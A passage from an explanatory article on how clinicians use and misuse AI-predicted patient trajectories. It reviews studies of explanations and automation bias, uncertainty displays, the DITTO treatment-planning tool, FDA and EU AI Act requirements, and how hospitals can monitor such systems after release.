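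The doctors did resist the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe, compared with 0.04 when it was safe. They probably knew from their own knowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, as any intensive care doctor should. Moderately wrong doses would be a harder test, and explanations might matter more for them.

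Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, found that doctors gave unsafe recommendations more attention than safe ones, but gave no more attention to the explanations for them. They stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but not always, and a human colleague persuaded a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation.

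### A small gain among dermatologists

Some results are more encouraging. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a system whose explanations use the signs that dermatologists look for. The system names a recognised feature of the mole and marks where that feature appears on the image. The researchers trained it partly on images that dermatologists had annotated in the same way.

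Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's prediction alone. They later diagnosed the same images with the prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with AI without explanations. Chanda and colleagues think the newer system did better partly because it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, instead of all of them. The newer system was also somewhat more accurate, and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks.

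The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images again. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors have limited memory for medical images, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular moles. They could still have improved with practice.

Even if the explanations caused the gain, they may not have helped dermatologists catch errors. The 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker together made 400 diagnoses in each phase. They disagreed with the AI 58 times without explanations and 45 times with them, so they accepted 13 more of its predictions. Their accuracy on the same images rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about nine more correct diagnoses.

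There were only two possible diagnoses, so accepting a right prediction always adds a correct answer and accepting a wrong one always removes one. If the AI made the same predictions in both phases, the dermatologists must have accepted 11 more right predictions and two more wrong ones:

- predictions accepted: 11 + 2 = 13
- correct diagnoses gained: 11 − 2 = 9

The gain in this group was not significant by itself (p = .31), and the figures are small, but they suggest that the explanations worked mainly by making dermatologists more willing to follow an AI that was usually right. This is still useful, but the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, as it did for laypeople. The system scored 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data but 76.9% on images from another clinic.

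### From images to patient trajectories

None of these experiments tested explanations of a predicted patient trajectory. Nagendran and colleagues' study comes closest because its doctors chose vasopressor doses for septic patients, but they saw a recommended dose rather than a predicted blood pressure.

Fluent text probably poses the same risk for trajectories. GPT-4o's rationale justified curves that GITO had predicted, just as the text in Xu and colleagues' study justified another model's predictions, so it is likely to sound as convincing for a wrong curve as for a right one. It is less clear how intensive care doctors would react, because they know far more about septic shock than laypeople know about moles, but predicting a patient's blood pressure twelve hours ahead is hard even for experts.

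Heat maps seemed to help when Kayser and colleagues combined them with text, so pointing to the evidence may also help with trajectories. A chart could mark the readings that most influenced the forecast. Suppose the septic patient's forecast rises mainly because of one reading of 78 mmHg, taken while the patient was moving. A nurse who saw that reading marked could measure the pressure again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues that researchers should find out whether people return to the original evidence, because their final decisions alone don't show this.

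This would expose only errors that come from the data. If the readings are all correct but the model has learned the wrong rate of recovery, the marked readings will look reasonable.

Researchers could test explanations of forecasts by adapting Kayser and colleagues' design. Clinicians would see right and wrong forecasts with a good explanation, a poor one or none, and researchers would calculate the gain and the loss separately. The study would have to be large. If clinicians correctly reject 60% of wrong forecasts without an explanation and 65% with one, researchers would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

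What-if trajectories are likely to be the hardest case, because confounding may leave no visible sign in an explanation. In the example of the 200 patients, where the model made a helpful treatment look harmful, a faithful explanation would show that the treatment increased the predicted risk. A language model could easily add a medically accurate account of the treatment's side effects. Both would be accurate, but like the misleading explanations on the chest X-rays, they would make the wrong curve easier to believe.

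## Choosing the display and the conditions for its use

Explanations don't reliably expose a wrong curve, so designers need other safeguards, such as changing what appears on the screen and when. A hospital can also refuse to use a curve for decisions that the evidence for the curve doesn't support.

Much of the evidence about design is opinion. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) identified 12 recurring designs in 43 papers and asked 12 health professionals about them. They did not test whether any of the designs improved clinical decisions.

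### Readings and predictions on one chart

Forecasting displays often put a patient's history and forecast on the same axes. Sheng and colleagues recommend making the two look similar so the connection is clear, and their participants found such charts easy to understand. But the similarity could lead a clinician to trust a prediction as much as a monitor reading.

A designer can keep the shared axes and still make clear which values were measured by showing each reading as a dot, drawing no line across long gaps, and starting the forecast after a visible break. The ward patient's chart would then have two dots six hours apart, and a nurse would see that nobody had measured the pressure at hour 3. Continuous monitoring produces too many readings for this, so the chart could show the lowest and highest value in each hour instead. The drawback is clutter, which some of AICare's users complained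 about even without these additions.

A curve isn't always the best choice. In *DITTO*, Wentzel, Attia and colleagues (2024) describe a display for planning throat cancer treatment. They moved some of its predictions from a bar chart to a table, partly because research suggests that people are less prone to confirmation bias when they read explicit values.

### Bands, cones and sampled futures

Even researchers misread intervals. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a chart until two averages were just significantly different. Many had serious misconceptions about what the error bars meant. Some were medical researchers, but the task was very different from reading a patient's chart.

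One alternative is the hypothetical outcome plot, which shows possible outcomes one after another as an animation. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these plots with error bars and violin plots in an online experiment with members of the public. People judged the relationship between two or three quantities much more accurately with the animated plots. The animation made little difference for most questions about a single quantity.

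This suggests that animation might help more with what-if curves than with a single forecast, because what-if curves require comparing two quantities. For example, a doctor may want to know how often the septic patient's blood pressure would end higher with a vasopressor than without one. However, watching 20 pairs of curves at half a second per pair would take ten seconds, and the doctor would have to keep count.

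Weather services draw a cone around a hurricane's predicted path, and it widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people could mistake the widening for the storm growing. People shown a set of possible paths instead made judgements that fitted the underlying probabilities better, but they gave too much weight to a single path if it crossed the place they were asked about. A clinician might similarly read a widening band as a patient becoming less stable, or give too much weight to a single simulated trajectory that ends in collapse.

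Neither the hurricane nor the animation experiment tested clinicians. The closest evidence from clinicians is an observation by Wentzel and colleagues, who used a histogram to show how unusual a patient was compared with the model's training data. Several physicians misread it, some assuming that it was best for a patient to be in the middle and others on the left.

For a forecast that can split, such as the septic patient's, static sampled paths seem the best choice, with a sentence underneath such as "pressure below 65 at hour 12 in 46% of simulations". The percentage should come from several hundred simulations, even if the chart shows only 20, because 20 give a rough estimate.

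None of these displays can reveal confounding. If a model has wrongly learned that a helpful drug is harmful, all 20 paths will reflect the same error, and they may lie close together.

### When there are too few comparable patients

Where overlap is poor, a display can print the number of comparable patients along the what-if curve or omit the curve. Sheng and colleagues describe a design similar to the first option, with a bar chart of patient numbers below a chart of how a prediction varies with one measurement. All 12 participants were interested, and one, a cancer specialist, said the numbers would show "areas where I might have less trust". Two kidney specialists warned that clinicians who know little about AI might struggle to connect the two charts.

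The number matters because small groups say very little. Suppose 40% of the comparable patients survived:

| Comparable patients | Survivors | 95% confidence interval for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5% to 85% |
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% |

DITTO can hide this problem. It estimates a treatment's effect by comparing similar patients who did and didn't receive it. If either group has fewer than five patients, the program loosens its definition of "similar" until both have at least five. The doctor therefore always gets a comparison, but the patients in it are less alike when overlap is poor. It would be safer to set a limit on how far the definition can be loosened and, if either group is still too small at that limit, to tell the doctor that the effect can't be estimated from the records.

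Withholding a trajectory also has drawbacks. The display goes blank for unusual patients, for whom clinicians may most want help. Clinicians may also take the blank as a reason not to treat, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests. The display should therefore show why there is no trajectory, such as "only three similar patients went without this drug", with a note that this is not evidence for or against treatment.

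### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A display can stay hidden until the clinician has entered a judgement. Nine of Sheng and colleagues' participants thought this might be especially useful for less experienced clinicians. Three objected that in an emergency, such as suspected sepsis, a high predicted risk should appear at once. That seems right for alarms, but a doctor comparing two treatment plans usually has time to enter an expected blood pressure and a preferred plan before seeing the curves.

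The order made little difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiment, but recording a doctor's first judgement before showing the curve would at least help a hospital tell whether the doctor followed the curve or would have made the same choice anyway.

Another common design hides the explanation until the clinician asks for it, typically after disagreeing with the AI. This saves time, but a clinician who makes the same mistake as the model has no reason to open the explanation.

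Designers can also add a prompt that asks physicians to scrutinise the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested this with advice from a language model. Such a prompt may also make physicians reject more correct advice, as the added text did for Lee and Chew's therapists. If a prompt prevented 15 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice but caused 5 for every 100 pieces of correct advice, it would improve decisions only if more than a quarter of the advice was wrong. The time it adds to each case also matters. A trial with 72 physicians is unlikely to detect small losses. If scores varied as much as in the earlier trial with 44 AI-trained physicians, it would be large enough to detect a difference of about six points in the average score.

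### How DITTO tried to support trust and doubt

Wentzel and colleagues designed DITTO to encourage both trust and scepticism. While developing it with cancer specialists, they found that some of them trusted their own experience over any neural network, whereas others trusted the model even when its output didn't make sense.

The system covers three decisions: chemotherapy before radiotherapy, chemotherapy alongside it, and surgery to remove lymph nodes from the neck. It was trained on data from 526 patients treated at one American cancer centre between 2003 and 2013. For each decision, it plots survival over five years with and without the treatment. Purple curves come from a neural network that simulates the patient, and green curves show what happened to similar patients. If the curves differ, the doctor has a reason to look more closely.

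DITTO also shows confidence bands and a symbol for how unusual the patient is. The symbol, which replaced a histogram that physicians had misread, is a thumbs-down if the patient is further from the training data than 75% of the patients in it, and a thumbs-up otherwise. It is easy to read, but it appears next to the treatment recommendation, so a hurried doctor could take a thumbs-up as approval of the treatment. The bands come from running the network at least 20 times with parts of it randomly switched off, and they represent the network's own variability. Wentzel and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals in one place and 90% in another.

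Eleven physicians tried an early version, and their feedback was very positive. Several especially liked seeing similar patients, but others had no interest in them and found the extra features distracting. The designers moved most of the details to optional tabs.

A cancer doctor and a data-mining researcher then used DITTO on two patients. For the first, an African American patient with a large tumour, the neural network predicted 89% survival, but only 40% of similar patients had survived two years. They found that the patient's race had raised the probability that DITTO recommended chemotherapy by 33 percentage points. When they changed the race to white, the recommendation reversed. This version of DITTO imitates doctors' past decisions, so it had probably learned the pattern from them. Race had almost no effect in the version that looks for the best predicted outcome.

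This is a good example of a disagreement leading to a useful discovery. The second patient is a less convincing example. DITTO advised against chemotherapy although the most similar patients had all received it, and the evaluators suggested that their doctors might have had other reasons, such as a patient having only one kidney. That may be true, but almost any recommendation could be defended this way.

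Agreement between the purple and green curves is also weaker evidence than it looks. The program finds similar patients using a neural network's internal summary of each patient, and both methods learned from the same hospital's records. If those records omit the reason doctors chose a treatment, both curves can be wrong in the same direction.

Most users preferred the version of DITTO that imitates doctors to the one that looks for the best outcome, perhaps because clinicians find familiar recommendations more plausible. But the version that imitates doctors was the one with the racial pattern, and Wentzel and colleagues acknowledge that users could take its explanations as justification for biased decisions. They did not measure whether DITTO changed treatment choices or helped doctors reject wrong advice.

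### Matching the claim to the evidence

Feng and colleagues propose that the evidence should become stronger as the claim does, from forecasts to what-if curves to rules for choosing treatment. They illustrate this with five stages for a sepsis model:

1. Define which patients count and when the clock starts. If a patient who received a drug at hour 10 counts as treated from hour 0, that patient cannot have died in the first ten hours, and the drug will look better than it is.
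2. Test the forecasts at successive times during the illness and in important groups of patients, because an average over all times can hide poor performance when decisions matter most.
3. Check overlap and the possible effect of unrecorded reasons for treatment before interpreting any difference between what-if curves.
4. Estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed the model's advice, and see whether the benefit survives a change of statistical method.
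5. Keep monitoring after release, and have the system withhold its advice or refer the case to a clinician when the supporting data become too thin.

For what-if curves, Feng and colleagues also recommend evidence from outside the model. A randomised trial is one source. Another is a difference in treatment that has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose one team of doctors gives a drug to 70% of its patients and another to 30%, and chance decides which team a patient gets. If 25% of the first team's patients die and 28% of the second's, the estimated effect of the drug is:

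(25 − 28) / (0.70 − 0.30) = −7.5 percentage points

This works only if the teams don't differ in any other way that affects survival. The result applies to patients whom one team would treat and the other wouldn't, and a developer can compare it with the model's what-if predictions for those patients.

The table adapts this approach to the displays in the septic patient's case. Its last row is stricter than the proposal by Feng and colleagues, who ask for randomised evidence where feasible.

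| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the past: "pressure has been falling since noon" | Visible readings and gaps; a test in which the developer hides some readings and checks the curve against them | A smooth curve that fits the notes |
| Forecast: "pressure will probably be 70 in 12 hours under usual care" | Tests on later patients and at the hospital that will use it; error against "no change", calibration and interval coverage at each horizon | A high AUC for death |
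| What-if estimate: "pressure would be 10 mmHg higher with the drug" | Everything required of a forecast; a clearly defined treatment; a method that adjusts for confounding; overlap for this patient; sensitivity analysis; agreement with a trial or similar outside evidence | Accurate forecasts, or success on simulated patients |
| Treatment recommendation: "start the drug" | Everything required of a what-if estimate; a study of how clinicians respond to wrong advice; a randomised trial in which patients fare better when clinicians have the recommendation | Doctors' approval, or agreement with past practice |

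By this standard, GITO's output goes beyond its evidence. A 40% preference for a vasopressor is a treatment recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues tested GITO's curves on simulated tumours and on the treatments that real patients received. HeRO's output is much more modest, indicating that an infant's risk is rising, and a trial of 3,003 infants supports its use.

The time a randomised trial takes doesn't justify presenting an untested recommendation as advice, because the developer can still offer the forecast alone. But models change every few months, so developers can fairly object to repeating the trial after every small update.

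The label on the screen also matters. Sheng and colleagues describe what-if tools in which users change laboratory values and see how the predicted risk changes. A kidney specialist with 30 years' experience imagined using such a tool to see how a patient's blood pressure would respond to a change in drugs. That response is a treatment effect, which a tool that only edits inputs can't estimate.

### What American and European rules require

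In the United States, some decision support software is legally a medical device and some isn't. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration draws the line. The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, reproduces its text. The guidance itself isn't binding, but it interprets four criteria in a law that is. Software for health professionals escapes device regulation only if it meets all four:

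- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information about the patient, or sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

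For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion.

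Most of the intensive care displays described so far would therefore count as devices. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, or that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, but generally not occasional vital signs. A tool for planning cancer treatment over several weeks has a better chance of meeting the criteria for non-device software, provided it doesn't analyse images.

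The fourth criterion is about what software enables clinicians to do, but the experiments give reason to doubt that clinicians will do it. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts deterioration. Participants weren't greatly concerned when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the study was accurate, but at the bedside nobody knows in advance whether an alert is accurate. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases. The most informative test would include planted errors.

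Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent this, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice.

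Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Cobalt confirms that these include medical devices. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients.

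Systems on the market before these dates generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, so a hospital could still be using an exempt display in 2029. Developers and hospitals must already support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The requirements for medical devices may also be reduced before they take effect. The 2026 regulation allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and other duties where device law gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. A separate Commission proposal would go further by moving medical devices to the part of the Act for products that are exempt from most of its direct requirements, including Article 14, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The UK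 Government expects the EU to adopt that proposal in the second quarter of 2027 (*COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*). Hospitals that want protection against automation bias should therefore put it in their contracts rather than wait for the law.

### Monitoring after release

Hospitals often track how many recommendations clinicians override. The total is hard to interpret unless it separates right advice from wrong advice. Take two hypothetical units that use the same system:

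| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice overridden | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 60% | 20% |
| All advice overridden, if 80% is right | 20% | 20% |
| All advice overridden, if 60% is right | 30% | 20% |

At first both units override 20% of the advice, but only Unit A's clinicians can tell good advice from bad. If the system gets worse, Unit A's rate rises and Unit B's stays the same. A steady override rate could therefore mean that the system still works or that nobody is checking it.

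Later readings can show whether a forecast was right, as long as staff didn't act on it. For treatment advice, a hospital could ask specialists to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or what happened to the patient. It should also look for deteriorations that the system didn't predict, since these never appear among the overrides.

Calibration can drift, so it needs regular checks. If a model assigns a 10% risk to 400 patients each month, it predicts 40 events a month. Chance alone would often produce anywhere from 28 to 52 events, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. With three months of data, the range narrows to about 0.83 to 1.17. A hospital that reacts to every bad month will make needless adjustments to the model, but if it waits a year, it may miss a real decline.

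Predictions can also change the outcomes later used to evaluate them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of collapse. Staff respond by treating them earlier, and only 20 collapse. The model now appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the developer halves its predictions to correct this, staff will see a 20% risk for the next 100 similar patients and may do less for them, so up to 40 could collapse.

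The opposite error is more dangerous because it looks like success. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of dying with full treatment, but a model predicts 90%. Because of the prediction, staff withdraw treatment from 75 of them, all of whom die. Of the other 25, 15 die:

75 + (0.60 × 25) = 90 deaths

The 90% prediction now looks perfectly calibrated, although 30 of the 75 patients would have survived with full treatment. Retraining the model on these records will reproduce the error.

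A hospital can reduce this problem by running the model silently before release, with staff unable to see its predictions. This provides a baseline, but the baseline goes out of date. After release, the hospital could keep calculating predictions for everyone and hide them for a small random share of patients, as the HeRO trial did for half its infants. Comparing the two groups would show how the display changes treatment and outcomes. Hiding predictions is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the display saves lives. A hospital could introduce a new display one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

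The hospital should record when each clinician saw a prediction, what they had planned beforehand and what they did next. An analyst can then at least try to separate the effects of the patient's illness from those of the clinician's response to the display. Scoring only the patients whose treatment stayed the same isn't enough. Staff may have left their treatment alone because those patients looked well, in which case the model would be judged on its easier cases.

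In Europe, developers of high-risk systems will have to run their own monitoring systems, and the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The developer knows when the model changed, and the hospital knows what its clinicians did and what happened to the patients, so a contract should require them to share this information.
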